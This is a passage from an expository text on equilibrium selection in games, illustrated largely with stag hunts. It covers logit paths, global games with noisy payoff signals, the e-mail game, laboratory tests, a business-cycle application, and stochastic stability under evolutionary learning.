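Theodore Turocy had claimed in 2005 that the logit path always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, shows that this is wrong, as the first game in the table illustrates. Let q₁ and q₂ be the thresholds used earlier for risk dominance, and let c be player 2's losses from deviating alone, added over the two equilibria, divided by player 1's. For six kinds of noise, including logit and the logarithmic term, the path selects the first equilibrium approximately when

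(1/2 − q₁) + √c (1/2 − q₂) > 0.

With c = 1 this is the condition for risk dominance, q₁ + q₂ < 1. For other values of c, the player with more at stake gets more weight. Zhang concludes that the type of noise makes little difference, which is fair for most games but not for those near the boundary, such as the second game in the table. Friedman and Mauersberger give conditions on the payoffs under which every type of noise in a broad class leads to the same equilibrium. The second game must violate these conditions, because the logit and logarithmic replies both belong to the class but lead to different equilibria in that game.

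Because the stakes affect which equilibrium is selected, so do the units of payoff. If we halve all of player 1's payoffs in the first game, A gives payoffs (5, 1) and B gives (2, 4). The sums of square roots are now 3.24 and 3.41, so the logarithmic path switches to B, although no player's preferences have changed. This rescaling does not affect risk dominance or Harsanyi's tracing procedure, where αᵢ rescales the logarithmic term along with the payoffs. To use the paths that start from λ = 0, we need a reason to compare one player's payoffs with another's.

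### Actions that nobody should use

A uniform start gives weight to bad actions as well as good ones. Zhang proves that, in a symmetric two-player game, adding a single strictly dominated action can make the path select any strict symmetric equilibrium. The table gives the row player's payoffs for an example based on the stag hunt, where the added action is to hunt a bear.

| | Stag | Hare | Bear |
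|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Bear** | 3 | −1 | 8 |

Bear always yields 1 less than stag, but it yields more than hare whenever the other hunter is at least as likely to choose bear as hare. Both players start with probability 1/3 on each action, and from then on each is more likely to choose bear than hare. As λ grows, the probability of bear goes to zero because stag dominates it. The probability of hare is even lower, so the path ends at (Stag, Stag). Harsanyi and Selten would delete bear before comparing the equilibria, which would leave the ordinary stag hunt.

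Even the number of outside options can change the logit path. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes a game in which players get $1.80 each for coordinating on one equilibrium and $0.90 each for the other, and adding a second outside option changes the path.

The logit path can also end at an equilibrium that trembling-hand perfection rules out. In one of Zhang's examples, player 1 can contribute by paying 1 to benefit player 2, and player 2 can pay 1 to fine player 1 for not contributing. Fining is weakly dominated because player 2 pays for it and gains nothing. If the fine is 5, the path ends with player 1 contributing for certain and player 2 planning to fine with probability 1/2. By then player 1 almost always contributes, so player 2 has almost no reason to drop the plan. If the fine is 4, the path ends with no contributions, though player 1's probability of contributing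 reaches about 70 per cent along the way.

### When players see only a sample

Sampling noise can remove the need for a path. In *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, Osawa (2026) studies a large population in which each person sees the actions of k others, treats that sample as representative, and responds by the logit rule. Osawa proves that if one action in a two-action coordination game is a best reply whenever at least a share 1/k of the population uses it, there is only one equilibrium at every level of logit noise, and it approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium as that noise vanishes.

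In the stag hunt, hare is a best reply if at least half of the others hunt hare, so the theorem applies with k = 2. A hunter who sees what two others did will hunt stag only if both of them did. If a share s of the population hunts stag, a share of about s² will want to, and s² equals s only when s is 0 or 1. With a little logit noise, some hunters hunt hare even after seeing two stag hunters, so s = 1 is no longer possible. The only equilibrium left is close to everyone hunting hare.

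With a sample of ten, a hunter hunts stag after seeing at least seven stag hunters. When nearly everyone hunts stag, samples with four or more hare hunters are very rare. An equilibrium near s = 1 therefore still exists when noise is low, and the population again has more than one equilibrium.

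## Can slight uncertainty about payoffs choose an equilibrium?

The rules described so far, apart from Nash's smoothing of his bargaining game, assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, instead studied global games, in which chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games and each player observes them with a small private error. They proved for games with two players and two actions that, as the errors shrink to zero, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leads the players to the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever the game they observe has two strict equilibria. Slight uncertainty about payoffs can therefore eliminate an equilibrium that survives every small tremble.

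### A stag hunt with an uncertain safe payoff

Van Damme illustrates the argument with a stag hunt in which the payoff from hunting hare depends on a number x, which we can think of as how plentiful hares are.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **Hare** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

If x is between 0 and 3, the game has the usual two strict equilibria. If x is below 0, hunting stag is better whatever the other hunter does, and if x is above 3, hunting hare is better whatever the other hunter does. The standard stag hunt has x = 2.

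Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 4, with all values equally likely. Each hunter sees x with an independent error of at most ε in either direction. Except near the ends of the range, a hunter who sees xᵢ expects x to equal xᵢ on average, and thinks the other hunter is as likely to have seen a higher number as a lower one. If the other hunts stag with probability p, stag yields 4p and hare yields xᵢ + p on average, so stag is better when

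3p > xᵢ.

A hunter who sees more than 3 hunts hare, because p cannot exceed 1. If a hunter sees exactly 3, the other has seen more than 3 with probability 1/2 and will then hunt hare. So p is at most 1/2, and hare is better by a wide enough margin that it is also better just below 3. This lowers the limit above which both hunters hunt hare, and we can repeat the argument from the new limit. The same reasoning works upwards from 0. The table shows the first four rounds when ε is 0.1.

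| Round | Stag is certain below | Hare is certain above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 2.64 |

At the upper limit, p is never more than 1/2, so hare is strictly better as long as the limit is above 3/2. The upper limit therefore keeps falling until it reaches 3/2, and the lower limit rises to the same point. Each hunter then hunts stag after seeing less than 3/2 and hare after seeing more. When x is 2, both see more than 3/2 and hunt hare, although each would get 4 if both hunted stag.

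A hunter who sees 2 knows that x is between 1.9 and 2.1, where hunting stag together is an equilibrium, and that the other hunter saw at most 2.2. But a hunter who saw 2.2 would have to allow that the first might have seen 2.4, and so on. After five such steps, the hunters have to consider an observation of 3, above which hare is dominant. If the errors are a tenth as large, the chain takes fifty steps but still reaches 3. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson call this the "remote influence" of games in which one action is dominant.

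Players can reach the same conclusion without working through the chain. Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that a player can simply treat the other player's two actions as equally likely and choose the best reply.

### What the result depends on

The deletion of strategies can start only where one action is dominant. For the hunters to settle on hare at x = 2, they must think it possible, however unlikely, that x is above 3, where hare is dominant. If they knew that x was always between 0.5 and 2.5, neither action would ever be dominant, and hunting stag after every observation would remain an equilibrium. If x could be below 0 but never above 2.5, the deletion could start only from low values of x, so it would establish stag up to 3/2 but leave x = 2 undecided.

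The uncertainty must also concern something that affects both hunters. In Rousseau's original story, a hare happens to run past one of them. Suppose hares are usually worth what they are in the standard game, but each hunter has an independent chance δ of meeting one worth leaving the stag for. A hunter who has not met one expects the other to hunt stag with probability 1 − δ, so both can still plan to hunt stag as long as δ is at most 1/3. Van Damme and Carlsson trace this kind of independent uncertainty to a 1973 paper by Harsanyi, who used it to justify all the equilibria of a typical game, including the mixed ones, so it doesn't help select among them.

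The uniform distributions are convenient but not essential in games with two players and two actions. Any smooth prior is almost flat over the short range of values consistent with a precise observation, so each hunter still thinks the other's observation is about equally likely to be higher or lower than their own. This no longer holds if the hunters know x almost as precisely before observing it as they do afterwards.

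### More than two hunters

Suppose n hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hunt it, in which case each gets 1. If anyone hunts hare, those who hunt stag get nothing. A hunter who hunts hare gets x, between 0 and 1, whatever the others do.

If the hunters see x with small errors from the same distribution, a hunter at the threshold is equally likely to have the lowest observation, the highest, or any rank in between. The others all hunt stag only if they have all seen a lower x, which has probability 1/n. The hunters therefore choose stag when

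1/n > x.

Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance gives a different condition. It starts from the belief that each of the others hunts stag independently with probability 1 − x, and so selects stag when

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x.

With three hunters and x = 0.35, risk dominance selects stag, because 0.65² is about 0.42, which is more than 0.35. The global game selects hare, because 1/3 is less than 0.35. All three hunting hare also maximises the game's potential, which is 0 in that case and 1 − 3x, or −0.05, when all three hunt stag.

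Van Damme and Carlsson compare these conditions with Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance and with Güth's 1990 proposal to compare products of losses for any number of players. The table gives the value of x at which each criterion switches from stag to hare.

| Criterion | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of losses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk dominance | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
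| Global game | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Resistance dominance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

The criteria diverge because they make different assumptions about how correlated the other hunters' choices are. Güth's proposal assumes the others all act alike, while resistance dominance assumes each randomizes independently. In the global game, the others' choices are correlated because they are all looking at the same x, and what they can observe determines how strongly. Deriving the correlation from what the hunters observe is an advantage over the other three criteria, whose starting beliefs are conventions. The product of losses also ignores the number of hunters, which is hard to accept when a single defector can spoil the hunt.

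### More than two actions

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions. Their theorem requires that actions be strategic complements, that a higher state of the world raise best replies, and that the lowest and highest actions each be dominant at extreme states. As the errors vanish, only one strategy profile survives the deletion of dominated strategies.

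However, that profile can depend on the distribution of the errors. Morris and Shin report that it does not in two-player games with two actions, in symmetric games with two actions and many players, or in symmetric two-player games with three actions. It can depend on the distribution in two-player games with four actions, even symmetric ones, and in three-player games with two actions if the players' payoffs differ. For example, in a model of currency crises by Corsetti and colleagues, one large trader faces many small ones, and the equilibrium selected depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have more precise information, however precise both are.

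The quadratic game with a = b = 2 becomes a global game if we add θx to player 1's payoff and θy to player 2's, and let each player see θ with a small error. Choosing 1 is dominant when θ is above 3, and choosing −1 is dominant when θ is below −3. This game has a potential, and under conditions that Morris and Shin describe, the players reach the equilibrium with the highest potential whatever the distribution of the errors. That equilibrium is (1, 1) when θ is positive and (−1, −1) when it is negative. At θ = 0, which is the original game, the two equilibria have equal potential. Each player then follows the sign of their own error, and if the errors are independent and symmetric, the signs differ half the time. Payoff uncertainty therefore cannot select between two equilibria that are mirror images of each other.

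### Public information

Players often have information in common as well as private information. Suppose that a forester announces an estimate of x to both hunters. Given the announcement, x is normally distributed around it with standard deviation τ, and each hunter then sees x with a normal private error of standard deviation σ. Morris and Shin derive an exact condition for uniqueness in a similar game. Adapted to the stag hunt, it guarantees a unique equilibrium after every possible announcement when

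9σ²(σ² + τ²) / [τ⁴(σ² + 2τ²)] ≤ 2π,

and otherwise there are several equilibria after some announcements. When σ is small compared with τ, the condition is roughly that σ be less than 1.18τ².

With τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the left side is about 5.8 and the equilibrium is unique. If the forester's estimate becomes as precise as the hunters' own, with τ also equal to 0.1, the left side rises to 600. After an announcement of 2, there are then two equilibria. In one, the hunters choose stag unless they expect x to be about 3 or more, and in the other, they choose hare unless they expect x to be about 0 or less. They face almost the same choice as under common knowledge. The equilibrium would become unique again only if their private errors fell below about 0.012.

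A precise announcement has this effect because it makes the other hunter's estimate predictable. A hunter who privately sees a number above the announced one expects the other to have seen a number closer to the announcement. A hunter at the threshold then no longer considers the other's two actions equally likely, as the original argument required.

An announcement can largely determine behaviour even when the equilibrium is unique. With τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, an announcement of 1.4 leads the hunters to choose stag unless they expect x to exceed 2.29. After an announcement of 1.6, they choose hare unless they expect x to be below 0.71. The announcement changes their own estimates only slightly, but it changes what each expects the other to do. Morris and Shin cite a 1998 study by Michael Chwe of Super Bowl television advertising that fits this pattern. The advertisers who paid a premium to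 reach so many viewers at once sold products that people want more when others buy them too, such as computers and beer, rather than goods like batteries.

The objection is serious for financial markets, where prices publicly reveal much of what individual traders know. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, reply that a global game can be useful for prediction even when several equilibria return. They identify predictions that hold in all of its equilibria and do not follow from the version with common knowledge, although these predictions do not determine which equilibrium is played.

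### Other small changes in beliefs

Both actions in the standard stag hunt are rationalizable, meaning that a hunter can justify either one with some reasonable belief about the other hunter. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Weinstein and Yildiz proved that a suitable small change in beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. A change is small if it barely affects what players believe about the payoffs, what they believe about one another's beliefs, and so on up to some high level. Beliefs at still higher levels can change completely. Like van Damme and Carlsson, Weinstein and Yildiz assumed that every action is dominant for some possible payoffs.

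Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game, which we can adapt to the stag hunt. Suppose x is either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and only the first hunter learns which. If x is 2, the first hunter's computer sends a message to the second's, which automatically confirms receipt. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 0.6, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each hunter sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

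If x is 4, the first hunter hunts hare. A second hunter who has received nothing thinks that x is probably 4 and does the same. A first hunter whose message has gone unanswered thinks there is a 71 per cent chance that the message, rather than the reply, was lost, and therefore also hunts hare. The same argument applies after any number of messages. Even when each hunter knows that x is 2, knows that the other knows it, and so on through fifty levels, both hunt hare.

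Replacing 4 with −1 makes stag dominant in the other case. Hunters who have exchanged fifty messages hold almost the same beliefs as before through dozens of levels. But each is now at least 71 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag, more than the required two-thirds, so both hunt stag. An outside observer who could check only the first few levels of the hunters' beliefs could not tell whether the value was 4 or −1.

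The theorem undermines the idea that slight uncertainty alone selects an equilibrium. The global game selects hare at x = 2 because of the particular way the hunters are uncertain.

### Robustness to incomplete information

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris had used a different standard of closeness in 1997. They count a game of incomplete information as close to the original game if, before anyone learns anything, the payoffs are almost certain to be the original ones. They call an equilibrium robust to incomplete information if every such game has an equilibrium in which the players almost always do what the original equilibrium prescribes. The e-mail examples above are not close in this sense, because x is 2 only half the time, so they do not count against either equilibrium.

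A version that does count removes the stag equilibrium. Suppose x is 4 with a probability of only 1 per cent, and each message is lost with probability 1 per cent. A hunter waiting for a message then thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other hunts hare, which is enough to make hare the best reply. So both always hunt hare, even though x is 2 with probability 99 per cent and they typically exchange many messages. The same method does not work for stag. A hunter must be more than two-thirds sure that the other hunts stag before doing the same, so messages would have to be lost more than half the time. A second hunter who received nothing would then usually conclude that x was 2 and the message was lost, so the chain of reasoning would never start.

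Morris and Shin describe the general result. Suppose each player's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least pᵢ to the others playing their equilibrium actions. The equilibrium is robust if these probabilities add up to no more than 1. In the standard stag hunt, the sum is 2/3 for hare and 4/3 for stag, so only hare meets this condition. Ui later proved that a profile is also robust if it is the only one that maximises a game's potential, as it is when the three hunters choose hare at x = 0.35. Robustness is a demanding test, however. Kajii and Morris found a game whose only equilibrium is strict but not robust.

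Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach for situations that actually have an earlier stage with known probabilities. They argue that in many others the modeller invents that stage to represent beliefs the players simply have. Hunters who have used the same forest for years may well know how often hares are plentiful. Traders in an unprecedented crisis have no comparable record, so the case for treating x = 2 as almost certain in advance is weaker.

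Another reply concerns the assumption that every action could be dominant. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that this assumption relaxes essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, and that in many settings the resulting test is more demanding than it needs to be. For instance, if everyone knows that x is never negative, hare is always a best reply to hare, and no change in beliefs about x can make stag the only rationalizable action. The choice of equilibrium then depends on which facts about the payoffs the players know for certain.

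### A laboratory test

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied global games to speculative attacks on currencies in 1998. In a simple version, an attack costs each trader 0.3 and pays 1 if the share of traders who attack is at least θ, the strength of the currency. If everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which all traders attack and another in which none do. Suppose instead that each trader observes θ with a small private error. A trader who is indifferent between attacking and not attacking then considers every share of attackers equally likely, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − θ in that trader's estimate. Traders therefore attack only when θ is below 0.7, although together they could profit from attacking at any θ up to 1.

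Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had subjects play games modelled on such attacks. In some sessions all subjects saw the true state, and in others each received a private signal. With private signals, the subjects' thresholds were closer to the global-game solution. With common information, subjects still coordinated on thresholds, but these shifted towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In the simple example, this would mean attacking at some values of θ above 0.7. When the experimenters varied the payoffs, behaviour changed in the direction the global-game solution predicts.

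The two kinds of session differed only slightly, and the points on which subjects coordinated were about equally predictable in both. According to the theory, only the sessions with private signals should have had a unique equilibrium. The experiment therefore supports the global-game threshold as a rough guide to behaviour, but gives much less support to the idea that people follow it because they lack common knowledge.

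### An application to recessions

*Coordinating Business Cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) uses a global game to explain why US output did not return to its earlier trend after the recession of 2007–2009. In the model, firms can pay a fixed cost to use a more productive technology, which is worthwhile only if demand is high. Demand is high when many other firms use the technology, so both high and low activity can be equilibria when payoffs are common knowledge.

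The model removes this ambiguity by giving each firm a private signal of current productivity before it chooses its technology. Last period's productivity is public. The main condition for uniqueness resembles the one for the hunters. The private error must be small compared with the *square* of the typical public uncertainty. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel estimated the precision of the signals from the spread of professional forecasts. Their figures imply a typical private error of about 0.09 per cent of productivity, which is below the condition's limit of about 0.14 per cent.

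The unique equilibrium still allows the economy to settle at either of two levels of activity. If firms have invested heavily in the past, capital is cheap and most of them choose the better technology, which leads to more investment. A large enough temporary shock can break this cycle and leave the economy at the lower level even after productivity has recovered. In simulations, the shocks of 2007–2009 were large enough to do this. Output also tends to fall further below its usual level than it rises above it, and the model reproduces part of this asymmetry. The skewness of output is −1.24 in the data, −0.46 in the model and zero in a standard business-cycle model without the coordination problem.

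Because the equilibrium depends on costs and demand, economists can also use the model to predict how a policy would affect coordination, which is difficult if an arbitrary signal determines the equilibrium. Government spending usually crowds out investment, which makes coordination on high activity harder. When activity is close to collapsing, however, government spending can prevent the collapse, and each extra dollar then raises output by as much as three dollars.

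The match with events after 2009 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel calibrated the model on the assumption that the economy had moved from the high level to the low one. Uniqueness also depends on prices revealing productivity only after firms have chosen their technology. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel acknowledge that several equilibria can return if prices provide precise enough public information, and they leave measuring that information to later work.

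## Does learning or evolution choose an equilibrium?

People who play the same game repeatedly can adjust to what the others have been doing instead of deducing an equilibrium in advance. Where they end up usually depends on where they start. Rare mistakes can remove this dependence in the long run, but the outcome then depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

### Adjustment without mistakes

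The quadratic game with a = b = 2 has equilibria at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If each player gradually moves in the direction that raises their own payoff, stopping at the ends of the interval, then away from the ends x changes at the rate −x + 2y and y at the rate −y + 2x. The sum x + y therefore changes at the rate x + y, and the difference x − y at the rate −3(x − y). The difference shrinks quickly while the sum moves away from zero. If x + y starts above zero, the players end at (1, 1), and if it starts below zero, they end at (−1, −1). They reach (0, 0) only if x + y starts at exactly zero.

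The players reach (1, 1) from (0.5, −0.4), for instance, but (−1, −1) from (0.5, −0.6). The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Here the two outer equilibria have basins of equal size, and the basin of (0, 0) is the line that separates those two basins.

In the quadratic game, (0, 0) is a strict equilibrium because each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action, yet almost any disturbance sends the players away from it. A player who moves alone from (0, 0) loses, but if both have moved a little in the same direction, each gains by going further. This instability cannot occur in a finite game, where every strict equilibrium attracts play from nearby under any evolutionary or adaptive process, as Hofbauer notes in *Equilibrium Selection*.

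The basins also depend on how fast each player adjusts, which the payoffs don't determine. If player 1 adjusts six times as fast as player 2, the rate of change of x + 4y is twice its value, so the border becomes x + 4y = 0. The slower player's starting point then counts four times as much as the faster player's, and a start at (0.5, −0.4) leads to (−1, −1) instead of (1, 1).

When a = b, the players also climb the game's potential, because each player's marginal payoff is the slope of the potential in that player's direction. But they reach a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Suppose we add x/2 to player 1's payoff and y/2 to player 2's. At (1, 1), the potential is now 2 and each player gets 2. At (−1, −1), the potential is 0 and each player gets 1. Players who start at (−0.6, −0.6) still end at (−1, −1).

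### Counting mistakes

Suppose twelve hunters play the stag hunt, and each is equally likely to meet any of the other eleven. In every period, some of them reconsider and choose the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. Stag is the best reply if more than two-thirds of the other eleven hunt stag, which means at least eight. If no one makes mistakes, everyone ends up hunting the same animal and continues to do so.

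Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied what happens when mistakes never stop. In the version that Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, sets out, each hunter does something other than the best reply with a small probability ε. If everyone hunts hare, eight hunters must switch to stag by mistake before any of the others would want to join them. If everyone hunts stag, four mistakes are enough, because each remaining stag hunter then sees only seven others hunting stag. (With eight on stag and four on hare, the population can go either way, depending on who reconsiders first.)

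If ε is 1 per cent, at least four hunters err in the same period about once in 215,000 periods, and at least eight do so about once in 21 trillion. The population therefore leaves stag far more easily than it leaves hare. Mistakes can also move the population from any state to any other, so the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on the starting point. As ε goes to zero, the share of time in which everyone hunts hare goes to 1, which makes hare the only stochastically stable state.

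In any symmetric game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, a large enough population selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in this way, because less than half the population has to err to reach it and more than half has to err to leave it. With more actions, the population selects an action by the same argument if that action is the only best reply whenever at least half of the others use it. Many games have no such action, including the game with the cycle A, B, C, in which each equilibrium risk-dominates the next.

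Peyton Young's model, also from 1993, has a separate group for each role in the game, such as buyers and sellers. In each period, one person from each group plays after seeing a random sample of recent games. If hunters see samples of ten games, four recent mistakes by people in one role can lead someone in the other role to switch from stag to hare, while a switch from hare to stag requires seven. Young likewise found that play in games where each player has two actions settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

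Whether learning selects a single equilibrium can depend on how players sample past games. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes a 1995 variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which players may draw the same past game several times. A hunter can then see one mistake often enough to switch to the other animal, so one mistake can upset either equilibrium, and both remain in the long run.

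### What kind of mistakes?

Counting mistakes gives the right answer only if they are about equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that there is often no reason to expect this. If mistakes are experiments, hunters who already get 4, the most the game offers, have little reason to experiment.

Suppose the probability of a mistake is ε when the population is close to hunting hare but ε^α when it is close to hunting stag. Leaving hare still takes eight mistakes, with a probability of order ε⁸. Leaving stag takes four, with a probability of order ε^(4α). If α is above 2, leaving stag is less likely than leaving hare when ε is small, so stag becomes stochastically stable. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that suitably chosen small mistake rates can make any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes, including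 any strict equilibrium, the long-run outcome with mistakes.

This works only if the error rates go to zero at different speeds. If hunters err a tenth as often near stag as near hare, leaving stag has a probability of order (ε/10)⁴, which is still larger than the ε⁸ for leaving hare once ε is below 0.1.

Bergin and Lipman also mention Myerson's idea that players should make a mistake much less often when it loses them more. In the stag hunt, this favors hare instead, since a hunter who switches alone loses 2 at the hare equilibrium but only 1 at the stag equilibrium. Two reasonable accounts of mistakes therefore favor different equilibria, and one cannot choose between them without a theory of why people err.

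Adding a dominated action can also reverse the result, as Kim and Wong showed in work that Weidenholzer describes. Suppose a hunter could set fire to the forest, and always loses 100 by doing so. Anyone who meets the arsonist loses 60 if hunting hare and 30 if hunting stag. If one of the twelve hunters sets a fire by mistake while the rest hunt hare, hunting hare yields −3.6 on average and hunting stag −2.7, so the others switch to stag. They keep hunting stag after the fire is out. One mistake is now enough to move the group from hare to stag, while moving it back still takes four.

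### Long waits and close neighbours

Even when everyone accepts the model of mistakes, the equilibrium it predicts may emerge too late to matter. In a population of 1,200, about 400 hunters would have to err at nearly the same time to move play away from stag. The expected wait grows exponentially with population size. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone may meet anyone else.

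The wait is much shorter if hunters interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 1,200 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two people beside them. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare puts the probability of stag at 1/2. This is below the 2/3 needed to make hunting stag worthwhile, so the hunter chooses hare. A single mistake can therefore spread when everyone is hunting stag. Once two adjacent hunters are hunting hare, neither wants to switch back, and their neighbours join them one by one until everyone is hunting hare. Switching everyone from hare to stag would take at least 600 mistakes, one by every second hunter.

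The number of mistakes needed to start the spread does not grow with the population, so the order of the waiting time as mistakes become rare does not grow either. This also weakens the other objections. Stag could survive on this circle only if α were above 600, which would make mistakes near stag implausibly rare. A fire would drive the arsonist's neighbours to hunt stag for a while, but the hare hunters further away would soon lead them to hunt hare again. Weidenholzer cautions that these results concern actions that are best replies when half of one's neighbours use them. In games without such an action, local and global interaction can lead to different equilibria.

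Local interaction may make mistakes unnecessary. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) shows that when players have only a few neighbours each, a random order of revision is enough to bring about the risk-dominant action in symmetric two-action games. On the circle, hare takes over without any mistakes if two adjacent hunters start with it. But if all 1,200 start with stag, at least one hunter must first choose hare by mistake.

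Ellison (2000) shows that evolution is also faster when it can proceed in small steps, with a stable stopping point after each. If the 1,200 hunters lived in 100 villages of twelve and hunted only within their own village, each village could switch to the new equilibrium after four mistakes and stay there while the others switched.

### Copying and moving

Best replies to recent play favour the safe action. Copying successful players may favour the efficient one, a result that Weidenholzer credits to Robson and Vega-Redondo. Suppose the twelve hunters pair off at random in each period, then all hunt whichever animal brought the higher average payoff. If everyone hunts hare and two hunters who switch to stag by mistake happen to meet, they get 4 each while the others get 2, and everyone can copy them. Returning to hare takes at least three mistakes. If three hunters switch to hare and each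 meets a stag hunter, they get 3 each, while the nine stag hunters average 2.67. In a larger population, two mistakes are still enough to move everyone to stag, but more than a fifth of the hunters must switch by mistake to move everyone back.

The ability to move has a similar effect. If hunters can choose where to live, those in a hare-hunting village do better by moving to a stag-hunting one, so the hare-hunting village empties. When some people cannot move, both conventions may last. The equilibrium therefore depends on whether people respond to what others do, to how well others do, or to the chance of finding better partners, none of which appears in the payoff table.

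### When noisy revision maximises the potential

The logit rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is its payoff, provides one theory of mistakes, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If the game has a potential P, players revise one at a time and all use the same λ, the long-run probability of each profile is proportional to

e^(λP).

To see why, take two profiles, a and b, that differ only in player i's action. When player i revises, the probabilities of choosing b and a are in the ratio e^(λ(uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a))). Because only i's action differs, this ratio equals e^(λ(P(b) − P(a))). If profiles have the probabilities above, moves from a to b and from b to a are equally common, so the probabilities do not change. As λ grows, they concentrate on the profile with the highest potential.

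The table shows how two hunters divide their time when the stag hunt's potential is 1 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently.

| λ | Both stag | Both hare | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | under 1% |

In the quadratic game with a = b = 2, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same potential, so players spend equal time near each, and this kind of noise does not select either equilibrium.

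Logit and equally likely mistakes select the same equilibrium in the two-hunter stag hunt, but they can select different ones when there are three hunters. In the earlier game, all three must hunt the stag to get 1 each, while a hare is always worth x. One mistake upsets stag and two are needed to upset hare, so counting mistakes selects hare for every x between 0 and 1. But the potential is higher at stag whenever x is below 1/3, so logit selects stag there. If x is 0.1, the hunter whose mistake upsets stag loses 0.9, while the two whose mistakes upset hare lose only 0.1 each. This small example illustrates Bergin and Lipman's point. Logit is a more careful theory of mistakes than a constant rate, but it is still an assumption.

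### Attitudes to risk

The payoffs in a game normally include the players' attitudes to risk already. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, instead treat the numbers as rewards that people may value differently. A player values an uncertain reward Z at

(1/β) log E[e^(βZ)],

where E is the average over what the opponent might do. A positive β means that the player likes risk, a negative β that the player dislikes it, and at zero the value is simply the average reward.

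They prove that each revision rule has a cutoff value of β in games like the stag hunt, where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case. In large populations, the higher-payoff equilibrium is stochastically stable above the cutoff and the safer one is stochastically stable below it. This holds both for equally likely mistakes and for logit, but their results for games with more than two actions cover only equally likely mistakes.

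In the standard stag hunt, the cutoff is about 0.28 when all mistakes are equally likely and about 0.42 under the logit rule. A hunter at the first cutoff values an even chance of 0 or 4 at about 2.5, and a hunter at the second values it at about 2.8. Between the two cutoffs, whether the population hunts stag or hare depends on the revision rule.

Ranking rewards by this formula is the same as maximising expected utility with an exponential utility function. The hunters are therefore in effect playing a stag hunt with different payoffs, and when mistakes are equally likely, the usual test of risk dominance applies to those payoffs.

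A population with mixed attitudes to risk can earn less on average than it would in either equilibrium. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example using the standard stag hunt. Thirty per cent of the hunters like risk (β = 2) and hunt stag if just over 2 per cent of the population does. The rest dislike risk (β = −0.5) and hunt stag only if about 88 per cent do. If the first group hunts stag and the second hunts hare, nobody wants to switch. The average reward is then 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone hunts hare and 4 if everyone hunts stag.

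Counting mistakes shows that this split also lasts. In a population of 1,000, 21 mistakes are enough to reach it from hare and 122 from stag, but leaving it takes at least 280. A planner could move such a population to stag by making enough people sufficiently fond of risk. Mohammadi and colleagues show that both the number of people changed and their fondness for risk must reach a minimum, so the planner cannot succeed by changing a few people drastically or almost everyone slightly. They have in mind artificial agents, whose designers can set attitudes to risk, which would be much harder to do with people.

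### An equilibrium can exist without being selected

*Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (Dong and Wu, 2026) applies logit revision to government debt. Banks and dealers can use a government bond as collateral or as a reference for other trades, but the systems for this are costly to maintain and worthwhile only if many others use the same bond. Adoption by nobody is therefore always an equilibrium. Equilibria with adoption also exist if the bond's quality, which depends on the depth of its market and how well it holds its value, is above a threshold. Logit revision selects the high-adoption equilibrium in the long run only if quality is above a second, higher threshold, which is less than twice the first.

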